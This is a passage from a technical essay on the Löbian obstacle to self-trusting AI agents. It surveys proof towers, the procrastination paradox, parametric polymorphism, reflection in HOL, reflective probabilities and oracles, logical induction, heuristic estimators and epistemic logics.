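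Replacing the reviewers with a long record of good behaviour would take a very large number of trials. As a rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 billion would therefore take 300 billion failure-free trials, or 25 years at a billion decisions a month. The record would cover decisions rather than rewrites, and the monitors would have to detect every failure. The trials would also come from present systems working under supervision, so they could provide little evidence about a much more capable system working without it.

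Fallenstein's conclusion is therefore also unproven. A chain might be a few dozen changes long, as Christiano expects, or a fixed checker might remain adequate for the whole chain.

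## What has been solved within proof systems

Logicians and MIRI's researchers have found several ways for a proof-based agent to approve a successor whose actions it cannot predict. None of them contradicts Löb's theorem. Each has a drawback, usually that the successor can prove less than its parent or that the agent must rely on an assumption it cannot check.

### A tower with three levels of trust

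Let T₀ be the dam agent's original proof system, which contains arithmetic and a description of the river, the gates and the streets. T₀ cannot prove that its own proofs about the gates are reliable, but we can make this claim an axiom of a new system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom

for every action b, if T₀ proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G.

T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂. Each new axiom is about the previous system, not the one that contains the axiom, so Löb's theorem does not apply. If T₀ is sound, the axiom added to form T₁ is true, so T₁ is also sound. The same reasoning applies to T₂ and T₃.

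An agent that starts with T₃ can hand over three times:

1. The first agent reasons in T₃ and can hand over to a faster program that reasons in T₂. It doesn't know what the program will do, but its code shows that it acts only on proofs in T₂. T₃ has an axiom that such proofs are reliable, so T₃ proves that handing over leads to G.
2. The second agent reasons in T₂. By the same argument, it hands over to a program that reasons in T₁.
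3. The third agent reasons in T₁ and hands over to a program that reasons in T₀.
4. The fourth agent has no axiom about the reliability of anyone's proofs. It can still open a gate by a hand's width, because it can prove directly that this is safe. But it cannot approve another program that reasons in T₀ without predicting what the program will do.

Handing over is an action, so the axiom about "every action b" already covers it, and the first agent does not have to foresee the later handovers.

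The fourth agent knows as much about rivers and gates as the first, but it has lost the ability to approve successors. It may need that ability sooner than expected, because even running unchanged until tomorrow counts as a handover. To have grounds for trusting its own reasoning the next morning, an agent would have to give up a level every night.

A higher tower only delays the point at which the handovers run out. One can combine all the finite levels into a single system, and an agent with that system can approve a successor at any finite level it chooses. If it chooses the thousandth, the successor has a thousand handovers left. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, recount that Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied towers that continue past all the finite levels in this way. However high such a tower goes, every descent through it ends after finitely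 many steps.

People already use the same idea in proof software. Fallenstein and Kumar describe an extension of the proof assistant Nuprl that adds a rule for inferring a sentence from the fact that it is provable. Each use of the rule has a level number, and the proof it relies on may use the rule only at lower levels.

### A chain with no last system

If trust runs out because the tower of systems has a lowest level, one could try to build a chain that never ends. In their tiling-agents paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered an infinite series of systems, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, in which each system proves that the next is sound. An agent using U₁ could approve a successor using U₂, which could approve one using U₃, and so on.

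Such a series can be consistent. One construction starts from a hypothetical number K, the code of the first proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Nearly all mathematicians think no such proof exists. If they are right, arithmetic still cannot prove that K doesn't exist, because that would amount to proving set theory consistent, which by Gödel's second theorem even set theory cannot do.

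If every system in the series assumes that K exists, the first agent can treat itself as standing at level K of the tower, its successor at level K − 1, and so on. Each agent trusts the next for the same reason that an agent with T₃ trusts one with T₂. For any particular number, such as a million, every agent can prove that K is larger by checking that no number up to it codes a contradiction. Subtracting one at each handover therefore never brings an agent to level 0.

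The countdown never ends because K does not exist, and every agent in the series believes something false. A different construction would not avoid this. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that if every system in an infinite series extends Peano Arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then every system has only nonstandard models, which contain extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers. At least one axiom of each system is therefore false of the ordinary numbers, so none of the systems is sound.

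### The button that nobody presses

The theorem takes its name from a paradox about an infinite line of agents, each active for one day. They share the goal that somebody presses a certain button on some day. Agent n reasons in Uₙ. If Uₙ proves that a later agent will press the button, agent n leaves it alone. Otherwise, agent n presses it.

On the first day, the first agent can reason as follows:

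1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. It will leave the button alone only if U₂ proves that a later agent will press it.
3. U₂ is sound, so in that case a later agent really will press it.
4. Either way, somebody will press the button after today.

U₁ can carry out this argument because it proves that U₂ is sound, so the first agent does not press the button. Every later agent reasons the same way about its successor, so no agent ever presses the button, even though every system in the series has proved that one will.

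This also proves that the systems are unsound. The proof uses only the assumption that each system proves the next one sound and the fact that the agents can describe the series in arithmetic.

A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares the agents' reasoning to a recursive definition with no base case, since each step correctly passes the job on without any step completing it. The commenter adds that the button does get pressed if the line of successors has to end, either because the universe is finite or the first agent built in a countdown. In the three-level tower, for example, the last agent cannot prove that anyone else will press the button, so it presses the button itself.

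The same commenter did not see why anyone needed to solve the paradox. No actual machine will have infinitely many successors, so in practice this failure would probably be a long delay. But an agent that trusts its successors in this way misses what a person sees at once, that somebody has to press the button. The model therefore leaves out something about how people reason, which matters more to someone like Soares, who wants a theory of reasoning, than to someone who wants a working machine.

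The false beliefs are also harmless for some goals. Suppose that a computer can calculate everything the agents do, and that their goal is for no gate *ever* to open by more than a hand's width. If U₁ proved this but a gate opened too far on day 40, U₁ could also prove the failure by a finite calculation, and would then have proved a contradiction. A consistent U₁ therefore never proves a false "never" statement of this kind. No finite calculation can expose a false "eventually" statement, because however many days have passed without anyone pressing the button, somebody might still press it tomorrow. An endless chain of trust could therefore keep the gates from opening too far, but it could not ensure that a job gets done.

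### Parametric polymorphism

Another way to let trust continue is to keep the countdown but hide the current number from the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper describes one such method, parametric polymorphism. A single proof has to work for many possible numbers, much as a polymorphic procedure in programming works for many types of data.

Take a proof system P with an extra symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the system does not specify. P has this axiom for every statement about κ:

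if κ > 0 and P proves the statement, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

The agent takes an action b only if P proves that b keeps the houses dry through κ more handovers. If κ is 0, P only has to prove that b keeps the houses dry until the next handover.

Now suppose the agent considers a successor with the same P and the same rule. There are two cases:

- If κ is 0, the agent only has to show that nothing floods before the next handover. It is about to hand over without touching the gates, so this is immediate.
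- If κ is greater than 0, take any action b that the successor might choose. P must have proved that b keeps the houses dry through κ handovers, so by the axiom b really does so through κ − 1. The present handover adds one, which brings the total back to κ.

The agent has therefore proved that handing over keeps the houses dry through κ handovers, whatever number κ is. Its successor can give the same proof for the next agent. The agents all use the same proof system and no generation is weaker than the one before, so this is a tiling agent.

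Löb's theorem does not make the agent approve the surge that would flood the town. To apply the theorem, P would have to prove unconditionally that "if P proves the surge is safe, then the surge is safe." P can prove this only if it assumes that κ is greater than 0, which it cannot prove.

Someone outside the system can show that these agents are safe forever. If κ is 0, the axiom is trivially true, so P is sound as long as its other axioms are true. If P is sound when κ is 5, the axiom is also true when κ is 6, because it then concerns only what holds for 5. The same step works for every number, so P is sound whichever number κ stands for. P cannot make this argument itself, because it would then have proved its own soundness.

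An agent of this kind must always allow for the possibility that κ is 0 and it has no trust left. For example, if it wanted the button pressed within κ handovers, it would have to prove this even for the case of no handovers, so it would have to press the button itself. This prevents endless procrastination, but it also stops the agent from ever leaving the job to a successor that would do it better.

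### Reflection in a working proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version of this idea in software using HOL (higher-order logic). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes HOL as a popular family of proof assistants, which are programs that help people write formal proofs and check every step.

Fallenstein and Kumar's method uses two copies of the logic HOL. Outer HOL is the one in which a person proves theorems. Inner HOL is a formal description of the same logic, written inside outer HOL, so that outer HOL can prove statements about what inner HOL can prove. They wanted to get from "inner HOL proves φ" to φ itself. Earlier work by Kumar and others had shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of it, that is, every structure that satisfies its axioms. Their program builds a particular model in which the inner version of a statement means the same as the outer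 version, and it produces a proof that the two match. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in that model, and so it is true in outer HOL as well. The code is about 1,800 lines long, with another 1,000 lines of proof script.

HOL cannot prove its own consistency, so the method needs an assumption beyond HOL's axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. A cardinal is the size of a set, and a strongly inaccessible one is an uncountable size too large to reach by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by joining a smaller number of smaller sets. A set of this size can contain a complete model of HOL.

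One such cardinal is enough for one level of trust. In general, if there are n + 1 of them, one inside another, then whatever inner HOL proves from the assumption that n exist is true. The cardinals therefore play the same role as the levels of the tower.

Fallenstein and Kumar consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. One safe design uses a fixed checker, as in the debate about long chains of self-modification. The checker allows a new version only with a proof that it won't overwrite the file before the next replacement, and it checks that the code for replacing versions hasn't changed.

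The design becomes harder to verify if new versions may also change how replacement works. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with all the later versions it permits, leaves the file alone for t updates. The system installs v only if it comes with a proof of this statement:

for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

The engineers have to prove the same statement about the original version, v₀. They do so in two steps:

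1. For t = 0, they check directly that v₀ leaves the file alone as long as nobody updates it.
2. For t + 1 updates, they assume that there are t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals. Any version v that v₀ installs comes with the required proof. The extra cardinal lets them conclude that the proof is right about t updates, so v is safe for t updates. Installing v was one more update, so v₀ is safe for t + 1.

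A later version can use the same argument to justify the next one, because each update uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to justify. The engineers still have to assume at the start that t nested inaccessible cardinals exist for every number t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this holds in some models of set theory if there is a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal so large that the number of inaccessible cardinals up to it equals its own size. They call this a much stronger assumption, though not an uncommon one in set theory.

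An external reviewer for Open Philanthropy knew of no general-purpose proof software before Fallenstein and Kumar's that could support a tower of trust of any chosen depth. The reviewer also found that nobody had yet used it to verify a self-updating program. Fallenstein and Kumar had explained how to verify their operating system but left building a self-modifying system to future work. The reviewer thought HOL still lacked a proof checker written inside HOL, which any such system would need. The reviewer also thought the approach might fail at a larger scale in ways that were hard to predict, and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin a similar project immediately.

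Soares agreed with this assessment. By September 2016 Kumar was leading a follow-up project, which was going slowly because HOL needed more development. Soares gave two reasons for continuing: writing an idea in code exposes any problems that an informal argument hides, and the work might encourage verification researchers to build tools for self-modifying systems.

The proof checker Milawa avoids the large cardinals by requiring a weaker guarantee. According to Fallenstein and Kumar, users can replace its entire checker if they supply a proof that every sentence the new checker can prove was already provable with the old one. This doesn't require proving that provable sentences are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the replacement. The new checker may be much faster, but it can't prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested that an extensible version of HOL could instead require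 a proof that the new checker is sound, which would also allow the new checker to prove more than the old one.

### Acting on what is assertible

One could also change the rule for when an agent may act. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Nik Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that may take an action once it has verified a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same proof system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine still may not act, because it knows only that A is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

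The machine's makers can fix this case simply by telling it to treat "A is provable" as permission for whatever A itself would permit. This adds no axiom, so the proof system stays consistent. But Weaver gives two cases in which the fix isn't enough. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that every instance of a general claim is provable, without being able to prove the general claim.

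The consistency of the machine's own proof system is an example of the second problem. For any number g, if g does not code a proof of 0 = 1, the system can prove this by calculation. If g does code such a proof, the system is inconsistent and can prove anything, including that g does not code one. The system can use this argument to prove that, for every g, the statement "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. But if it could always pass from "every case is provable" to "every case is true", it could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

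Weaver's solution is to have the machine reason about whether a sentence is *assertible*, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. One of his axioms for this notion, which he calls capture, states that if A holds, then A is assertible. He leaves out the reverse, "if A is assertible, then A", because accepting it would mean trusting every justification, including those that depend on this very principle. He also uses intuitionistic logic, in which one cannot just assume that either a sentence or its negation holds. His system keeps that assumption for ordinary arithmetic but drops it for sentences about assertibility.

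These restrictions block the liar paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is assertible, so L does not hold. Proving that L also holds would complete the contradiction, but that step needs the missing principle.

Weaver's system proves a single sentence stating that everything it proves is assertible. It first shows that its axioms are assertible, then that each step of a proof preserves assertibility. Weaver also shows that if the arithmetic he starts from is sound, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. A machine that acted on assertible sentences could therefore rely on its assistant's report without checking the proof, and this would never lead it to act on a false sentence of arithmetic.

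A successor that follows the same rule as the machine is harder to approve than an assistant. Suppose the successor acts because it has proved that A is assertible. The machine can conclude only that it is assertible that A is assertible. Weaver's axioms do not let the machine remove the extra layer, so every generation adds another. His theorem also covers sentences with any number of these layers, so the machine could safely accept them all. But to approve a successor that did the same, the machine would have to reason about a proof with an unknown number of layers, which looks very much like the problem of "either A is true or A is provable".

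### Soundness as a belief outside the logic

Morgan Rogers argues in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that the obstacle comes from treating an agent as nothing more than a proof system. A proof system consists of symbols and rules. Its sentences are about a dam, for example, only if something connects the symbols to the actual river and gates, and the truth of its conclusions depends on that connection. A chess program built without castling may follow its rules of inference perfectly and still reach false conclusions about a game.

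Rogers concludes that any agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe, outside the proof system, that its proofs fit its surroundings. If this belief justifies relying on its own proofs, it also justifies relying on a successor's proofs in the same system. The agent would hold the belief without certainty and test it against experience. When a conclusion turned out to be false, the agent would revise its logic or how it applies that logic.

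A commenter on the post raised the main objection. If the agent believes that the proof system, L, is sound, it can trust agents that use only L. But it has no grounds for trusting an agent that also relies on the belief that L is sound, and it is such an agent itself, so it still cannot trust itself. One could try a belief that asserts its own soundness as well as L's, but this leads to a contradiction in a formal system strong enough for Gödel's theorems.

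Rogers answered that the successor does not need the belief as long as it produces only proofs in L. This is correct for a helper like Weaver's assistant. But a successor that has to approve further successors does need the belief, and its parent then needs another belief that covers this one. This recreates the finite tower, with beliefs in place of axioms.

The commenter also asked what the agent would do differently. Rogers had replied that the belief does not change the agent's reasoning. But if nothing about the agent changes, the original derivation of the obstacle still applies to it. The objection seems right to me as far as proof is concerned. Rogers's suggestion that agents learn from experience how reliable they are is more promising, but it means no longer requiring proof.

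### Why not stop at a finite depth?

The Open Philanthropy adviser who was more dismissive of this research suggested easier solutions, including the finite tower. A tower with a billion levels is hardly more difficult to define than one with three, since a single short definition covers every level. If Christiano is right that an AI will need only tens of major changes, a hundred levels would be plenty. A billion might be enough even for Fallenstein's forecast, as long as the agent did not use up levels too quickly by relying on its own later reasoning.

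Soares replied that MIRI had no proof-based agent it wanted to run. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but he comes close to conceding the practical point. Anyone who did want to run such an agent could probably choose a very large number and ignore Löb's theorem.

The adviser's other suggestion was a modular agent with axioms that would let it improve some parts as long as they kept certain fairly weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried this and "quickly found that it doesn't help with this problem". He did not explain why, but one likely reason is that Löb's theorem applies to weak properties as well as strong ones. Suppose a proof system has the axiom that if it proves a part never opens a gate by more than a hand's width, then the part never does. The system would then prove this of *every* part, including one that opens all the gates.

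A modular agent can still check many new parts directly while keeping its proof checker unchanged. But this doesn't help once the agent has to replace that checker with a stronger one, a limit that applies to any fixed checker. The adviser accepted that it was reasonable for MIRI not to be fully satisfied with either approach.

| Approach | Main assumption | How far trust extends | Remaining defect |
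|---|---|---|---|
| Finite tower | The lowest system is sound | One handover for each level | The last agent cannot approve an equal |
| Chain with no last system | Something false about the ordinary numbers | Without end | Agents may leave a job to their successors for ever |
| Parametric polymorphism | The system is sound apart from the axiom about κ | Without end, to agents with the same system | An agent cannot leave an unfinished job to its successor |
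| Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection in HOL | For every t, there are t nested inaccessible cardinals | Any number of updates | The 2016 review found no self-updating program verified with it |
| Milawa's replacement rule | The original checker is reliable | Any number of replacements | A new checker can never prove more than the old one |
| Weaver's assertibility | The underlying arithmetic is sound | To an assistant's proofs, with another layer for each further generation | Nothing leads from "assertible" to "true" |
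| Rogers's belief outside the logic | The logic fits the agent's surroundings | To agents that only produce proofs in L | The agent cannot trust others that share its belief |
| Modular design | The part that judges proofs stays fixed | To parts that the agent can check directly | The agent cannot approve a stronger judge |

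## Does the obstacle return when probabilities replace proofs?

Several sceptics expect an agent that reasons with probabilities to escape the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein expected diagonal arguments to cause trouble for simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning too. Both sides are partly right, because three separate difficulties could return, and a method that removes one may leave the others in place:

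- *No exact self-description*: the reasoner cannot correctly state all of its own outputs or probabilities.
- *No self-trust*: the reasoner has no general grounds for relying on conclusions that it will reach later.
- *Endless deferral*: the reasoner trusts its successors and leaves a job to them for ever, as in the procrastination paradox.

### A program that does the opposite

Let Q be any program that reads the text of another program and returns the probability that the other program will print 1. Q can use logic, statistics or a neural network, as long as it always finishes. Anyone who has Q can write a contrary program, C, that works as follows:

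1. C runs Q on C's own text.
2. If Q returns one half or more, C prints 0.
3. If Q returns less than one half, C prints 1.

If Q returns 90%, C prints 0, and if Q returns 10%, C prints 1. Whatever Q returns is off by at least one half. Q can keep its error close to one half by returning values near 50%, but no computable predictor can avoid an error of at least that size.

Q may still be very useful. C defeats only the predictor it contains, and only if C has time to finish running that predictor. If Q takes a million steps and C has to print within a thousand, C can't finish running Q, and Q can predict C by running it. A predictor can therefore be right about every program that has much less computing time than the predictor has. But an agent judging its successor usually has less computing time than the successor will have.

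This conflict can arise in a simple game, without anyone writing a contrary program. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, give the example of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that use no randomness, and each knows the other's code and predicts the other correctly. If the first chooses heads, the second will choose tails, but then the first would have predicted this and chosen tails as well. No pair of choices is consistent with both predictions. If each player instead tries to run the other's code, neither ever finishes.

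### The probabilistic liar

The same conflict can arise inside a single reasoner. Let P(φ) be the probability the reasoner assigns to a sentence φ, and suppose its language has a symbol for P. By the diagonalization lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is below one half". Christiano's example of an agent learning about its own probability was harmless because the sentence referred to an earlier probability, whereas G refers to the reasoner's current one.

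Suppose the reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly, so that it gives probability 1 to every true claim about them and 0 to every false one. There are two cases:

- If P(G) is below one half, the reasoner gives probability 1 to "P(G) is below one half". That claim is equivalent to G, so P(G) is 1.
- If P(G) is one half or more, the reasoner gives the same claim probability 0, so P(G) is 0.

Both cases are contradictory, so no reasoner can have such knowledge.

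The contradiction disappears if the reasoner's knowledge of its own probabilities is slightly imprecise. Suppose P(G) is exactly one half. The reasoner is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and even between 0.499999 and 0.500001. It is uncertain only whether P(G) is a tiny amount below one half, and it gives this a probability of one half. That claim is equivalent to G, so the reasoner's probabilities are consistent.

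The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* does the same with a threshold of 30%. The reasoner then assigns a 30% chance to its probability being slightly under the threshold and a 70% chance to its being slightly over. A reply to the post compares this to ordinary programming, where it is unwise to test whether two decimal numbers are exactly equal.

### A probability assignment that describes itself

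In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that this solution works for every sentence at once. Their reflection principle requires that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

P is the actual assignment of probabilities outside the quotation marks and a symbol in the reasoner's language inside them. The sentence φ may itself mention P. The online guide *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that replacing "if … then" with "if and only if" leads to a contradiction, just as exact self-knowledge does.

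To prove that such an assignment exists, they looked for a fixed point, an assignment that satisfies the requirements it creates for itself. The idea is easiest to see with G alone. Suppose G's actual probability is x, and a second assignment is certain of every true statement of the form "x lies between a and b". What probability can the second assignment give to G?

- If x is below one half, it must give G probability 1.
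- If x is above one half, it must give G probability 0.
- If x is exactly one half, every true interval around x includes numbers on both sides. The second assignment can give G any probability from 0 to 1.

An assignment can describe itself only if its x is one of the values that x permits, which happens only when x is one half. If the second assignment had to represent x exactly, the only value permitted at one half would be 0, so no assignment could describe itself.

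The full proof considers all coherent assignments together. An assignment P is coherent if it gives theorems probability 1 and contradictions probability 0, and if P(φ) is always the sum of P(φ and ψ) and P(φ and not ψ). For each coherent P, let f(P) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true interval statement about P. This set is never empty, and any mixture of two of its members is also a member. If assignments P₁, P₂, … approach P, and members of f(P₁), f(P₂), … approach an assignment Q, then Q belongs to f(P). Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own f(P), and this P satisfies the reflection principle.

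MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a language that cannot define its own truth can still contain its own probability function. The result largely solves the problem of self-description, but *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* said that the Löbian obstacle remained. The proof shows that a suitable probability function exists without showing how to compute it, and nobody had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use one.

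Self-trust is a more serious problem. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, an assignment that satisfies the reflection principle must give probability 0 to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies the principle. One way to see why is to take a sentence H that is equivalent to "P(H) is below 1":

1. If P(H) were below 1, the reflection principle would give "P(H) is below 1" probability 1. H would then have probability 1 too, which is a contradiction. So P(H) is 1.
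2. Since H is equivalent to "P(H) is below 1", the assignment gives this false statement probability 1. The mistake is infinitesimal, because the assignment is also certain that P(H) is above 0.999999.
3. Let R be the statement that P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle. The reasoner can carry out step 1 itself, so it is certain that if R holds, P(H) is exactly 1.
4. But it gives "P(H) is exactly 1" probability 0, so it must also give R probability 0.

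A sound proof system can neither prove nor disprove its own soundness. This reasoner, by contrast, is certain that a true statement about its own reliability is false. The walkthrough mentions that P might be able to satisfy and endorse a weaker principle, but nobody knew at the time whether any such principle was strong enough to be useful.

The principle also permits bad decisions. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gave an example using a sentence G′ that is equivalent to "P(G′) is below 10%", which forces P(G′) to be 10%. An agent can choose option A, which pays $10 if G′ is false and nothing otherwise, or option B, which pays $5. Option A is worth $9 on average, so the agent should take it. But an assignment can satisfy the principle while giving probability 1 to the agent taking B, and a probability above 50% to G′ if the agent takes A. The agent then expects less than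 $5 from A and takes B, as predicted. This can happen because the principle places hardly any limits on what the agent expects from actions it is certain it won't take.

*How to express self-referential probability* develops a different treatment, in which some self-referential sentences have only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. This also avoids the contradictions, but an agent choosing between A and B would still need a rule for acting on a range.

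### Oracles that answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a similar fixed point to let programs predict one another. They imagined an oracle, a device that answers questions by unspecified means. A program can ask it whether a machine M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if M consults the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

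A contrary machine can ask the oracle whether the machine will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, so the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. The oracle's chance of saying "yes" must be one half because any other chance would move the machine's probability away from the threshold.

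An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and the agent values these at 1 and 0.75. It describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375.

The agent asks whether this probability is above one half. The answer is "no", so it takes action 0. The probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better, even if the values depend on other agents that use the oracle in the same way.

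In Matching Pennies, two such agents each play heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that these agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, and, conversely, that for every Nash equilibrium some oracle produces it. The agents treat each other as ordinary parts of their surroundings, and the oracle's random answers prevent the contradiction.

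An ordinary computer has no such oracle. But any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can construct one for a finite, self-contained set of questions about machines that consult the oracle only a limited number of times. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this work to strategies that are limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its output until it settles on the right one, though there is no general way to tell when it has settled.

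Reflective oracles do not prevent endless deferral. Fallenstein and colleagues also define a version for machines that may run forever, and this version may give any answer about a machine that never outputs anything. Suppose a machine searches through the days after today and outputs 1 when it finds an agent that presses the button. Each day's agent asks the oracle whether this search will output 1. The oracle can answer "yes" every day, so every agent leaves the button alone. The search then never ends, so the oracle's rules allow all of these answers.

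### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that an ordinary computer could in principle run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them while a slower process finds proofs.

The reasoner's probabilities work like prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 50% one day, anyone can buy a share from it or sell one to it for 50 cents that day. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy with limited potential losses can earn unlimited profits from it. "Efficient" means that the time needed to work out the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

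If the inductor misses a pattern, some trader can profit until the prices change. Suppose the inductor kept giving a 30% probability to claims that a late digit of π is a 7. A trader could sell it shares in those claims and lose only about one time in ten, so the price must move towards 10%.

The probabilistic liar becomes a sequence of sentences, one for each day, each stating that the inductor's price for it that day is below 50 cents. If the price were repeatedly 40 cents, those sentences would be true, and a trader could profit by buying shares worth a dollar. If it were repeatedly 60 cents, they would be false, and a trader could profit by selling worthless shares. The price therefore approaches 50 cents. A trader can't profit from tiny differences around that price, because Garrabrant and colleagues require every strategy to change its trades gradually as prices change. This requirement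 has the same effect as the slight imprecision in the 2013 result.

A logical inductor also comes to trust proof systems from experience. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. On day n, the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that Peano Arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols, and this probability approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for stronger systems that are consistent. A program that assumed every system to be consistent until someone found a contradiction could do this too. But the inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent systems long before anyone could find the contradiction, provided that an efficient program can list those systems.

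The inductor's probability that Peano Arithmetic has no contradiction of any length settles strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues connect this uncertainty to non-standard numbers.

The self-trust theorem compares the inductor's probabilities on day n with those on a later day m. In simplified form, it is

Pₙ(φ given that Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p.

In words, if the inductor learned today that it will later give φ a probability above p, it would give φ a probability of at least about p today. The sign ≳ allows for an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a gradual one and applies to an efficiently listed sequence of sentences, one for each day.

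Suppose the agent at the dam is 70% sure that a certain gate setting is safe. If it learned that tomorrow, after more calculation, it would be at least 95% sure, it would raise today's figure to about 95%. This is because, if the inductor regularly gave such sentences a lower probability, a trader could profit by buying shares in them at the low price now, on condition that the later price turned out high, and selling them at the higher price.

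The proof-based agent lacked this kind of self-trust. The inductor can trust its later conclusions without knowing what they will be or assuming that they are always true. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the inductor has no rule that always lets it infer φ from "I will conclude φ". This result is also the possibility proof that Christiano had found missing in 2013, at least for beliefs.

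The theorem would still be of little use to an engineer. Its guarantee is asymptotic, so it applies only in the limit as the number of days grows. Before then, the agent could make any finite number of bad judgements, and one of those could lead to an irreversible change to its goals. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently and the known bounds on how quickly it improves are poor.

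A logical inductor also produces beliefs but doesn't choose actions. The shorter paper *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) says it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about counterpossibilities, meaning what would follow if something logically impossible were true. An agent faces such questions when it considers an action its own program will certainly not take, as in the choice between $10 and $5. The self-trust theorem covers only the same inductor at a later date, so a successor with a rewritten program would need a separate argument.

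Logical induction gives partial protection against endless deferral. If nobody ever presses the button, the inductor eventually learns not to expect a press within any computable number of days, so an agent with a deadline would stop relying on its successors. But if the inductor's proof system can't rule out a later press, the inductor always keeps some positive probability that one will come. An agent that only wanted somebody to press the button *eventually* might go on waiting.

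### Estimates that remain open to revision

In 2022 the research group ARC suggested another way to get self-trust. It was looking for a *heuristic estimator*, a method that takes arguments about a quantity and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof, which is final, the guess can change when the estimator is given more arguments.

Such an estimator presumes that things are unrelated until it has an argument that they are related. If each of two gate motors fails on one night in a hundred, its first estimate is that both fail on one night in ten thousand. If someone then points out that both motors use the same power line, which fails on one night in five hundred, the estimate rises to at least one in five hundred. The first estimate was wrong, but it was reasonable given the arguments available at the time.

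An estimator could treat its own reliability in the same way, presuming that its later estimates are right on average and dropping that presumption wherever an argument shows it fails, as with the probabilistic liar. In the proof of Löb's theorem, by contrast, the system relies on "if P is provable, then P" in every case, including the self-referential one. ARC therefore thought estimators with revisable conclusions might be able to trust themselves.

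The idea is plausible, but ARC had no estimator that met all of its own requirements, so nobody could check whether the self-trust would be consistent. Heuristic estimators might be practical, unlike logical induction, but there is no proof that they are possible, as there is for logical induction.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and computer scientists often describe agents with formal logics of knowledge or belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, found that the most common of these logics become inconsistent if the agents can consider sentences about their own knowledge or beliefs.

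The standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, contain these principles, among others:

- *Truth*: whatever the agent knows is true.
- *Necessitation*: the agent knows whatever the logic proves.
- *Positive introspection*: if the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.

They also let the agent draw conclusions from what it knows. If the logic also has self-referential sentences, the proof of Löb's theorem works with "the agent knows" in place of "T proves". Since the logic already contains "if the agent knows φ, then φ" for every φ, the agent then knows every sentence, including contradictions.

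KD45, the usual logic of belief, assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction, but not that its beliefs are true. Even this weaker assumption conflicts with Löb's theorem. The logic proves "if the agent believes a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", because the "if" clause is false. By necessitation, the agent believes this conditional. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction.

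Ahrenbach's repair replaces positive introspection, for both knowledge and belief, with a weaker condition. If the agent believes a statement, it doesn't also believe that it fails to know that statement. Without positive introspection, the proof of Löb's theorem no longer works.

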